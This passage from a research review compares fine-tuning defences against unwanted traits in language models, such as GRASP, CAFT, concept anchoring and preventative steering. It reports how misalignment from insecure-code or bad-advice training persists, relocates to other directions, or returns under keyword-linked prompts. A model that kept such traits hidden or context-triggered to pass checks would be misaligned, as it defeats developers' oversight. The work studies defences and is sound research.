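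Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that CAFT removes too much, because the pretrained model may need the concept for the task itself. A model learning to write about security, for instance, may need to represent malicious intent. They want to stop fine-tuning from making the model rely on the concept more, without changing how the model already uses it.

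Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once without protection and examines how each weight matrix changed. The largest part of the change connects one direction that the matrix reads, v, to one that it writes, u. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, removing that connection from every gradient G:

G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

If the original weights already had a connection of strength 0.3 from v to u, training leaves it at about 0.3. GRASP doesn't require anyone to name or label the unwanted trait, but it does assume that the trait is the same in every example and dominates the update. If the largest change came from the task instead, GRASP would block part of what the model needs to learn for the task.

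In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98 per cent of the gain on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

### Anchoring in a transformer

CAFT, GRASP and preventative steering work on language models to some degree, but anchoring has not yet been applied to them. *SCA2*, the code repository for the follow-up project, describes a plan to move from small transformers to small language models and then to fine-tuning with real safety targets, probably starting with sycophancy.

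The project has anchored red in a small transformer with 64-dimensional activations. The model learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple", and the researchers labelled whole equations instead of single words. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the accuracy of models without an anchor.

At first, the anchor pulled every position in a labelled equation towards red, including the plus and equals signs, and pulled other colours towards it too. Penalties for using red's dimension separated the colours again. The researchers also concentrated the pull on whichever positions were already closest to the anchor, and most of the alignment then appeared at the word "red". This showed that they could place a concept in a transformer, but they had not yet tested whether they could control it there by suppressing or deleting it.

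Control may be harder in a transformer than in the autoencoder, because a transformer has no bottleneck like the four or five numbers that carry all the autoencoder's information about a colour. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the colour work by its authors, raises the possibility that a transformer could bypass an edit through the residual stream or by using attention to retrieve the concept from an earlier token. The summary also leaves open how many concepts can have anchors before performance suffers.

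### Labelling something harder than red

The noise in the colour labels was unusually benign. Most missing labels did no harm because the anchor applies only to labelled examples, and most wrong labels went to colours close to red. The experiment therefore shows that anchoring tolerates randomly missing labels and wrong labels on similar colours.

Labels for deception would probably contain a different, systematic kind of error. If an automated labeller mistakes hedged or evasive writing for deception, the anchor will pull hedging towards the chosen direction too, and more labels of the same kind won't correct this. Deleting the dimension could then make the model overconfident without preventing fluent lies. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* acknowledges that concepts such as deception and harmfulness are more subjective and harder to label than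 colours.

Labelling whole passages adds another difficulty, because most tokens in a passage that contains one lie have nothing to do with lying. The colour transformer had a similar problem with its plus and equals signs, but each of its equations had only a few positions, and one of them was clearly the red one.

### Can the concept end up somewhere else?

If training penalises one way of representing a concept, a network may learn another way. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues that anchoring does not create this pressure, because it penalises the network only for representing red in the wrong place. This argument is fair for the plain anchor, but less clearly so for the isolated network, where the early penalties push every example, including red, out of the reserved dimension before the anchor brings red back.

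An anchor also doesn't prevent the network from storing a second copy of the concept. If red's activation is exactly v, it has no perpendicular component, because activations lie on a unit sphere. But if its cosine with v is 0.9, the perpendicular component has a length of 0.44. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that component could easily contain a second representation of red, and deletion would rescale it to full length. The colour decoder couldn't recover red after deletion, but its weights were fixed, so training a new decoder on the edited activations would be a stricter test. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that deletion may leave traces that help someone recover the concept.

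Fine-tuning methods face more pressure, since the training data reward the very trait the developers want to keep out. Grant and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this directly. They changed only the part of the gradient that lay along the "evil" vector, at every layer and token, and fine-tuned for one epoch without adding any vector to the activations. These are the resulting evil scores:

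| Gradient along the "evil" vector | Evil training data | Ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced to reduce evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to increase evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

Pushing along the direction had a very large effect, but the model became about as evil when training gave no direct signal along it. The model may have learned the trait in other directions, which would be relocation, or weight changes made for other reasons may have raised the "evil" projection anyway. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The one-dimensional example is too simple to account for this result, because in it p would stay at 1 and the model would learn nothing.

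The result shows that blocking the training signal along one direction is not enough to stop a model from acquiring a trait. It doesn't refute CAFT, which also removes the component from the activations, so later layers can't learn to use it. GRASP's results are more encouraging, perhaps because it blocks the connection that a trial fine-tuning run used, whereas a persona vector comes from comparing activations and may not be the main route by which training changes the model.

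A trait can also remain in the model but appear only in some contexts. Riché and colleagues found this with inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction to bring out the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and then drops the instruction. The trait seemed to be gone, but prompts that shared keywords with the instruction, or even negated it, could bring it back. Grant and colleagues found a similar dependence on context with preventative steering, which uses no such instruction. Most of the evil that remained after steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. A test with an unfamiliar prompt would therefore have made the defence look better than it was.
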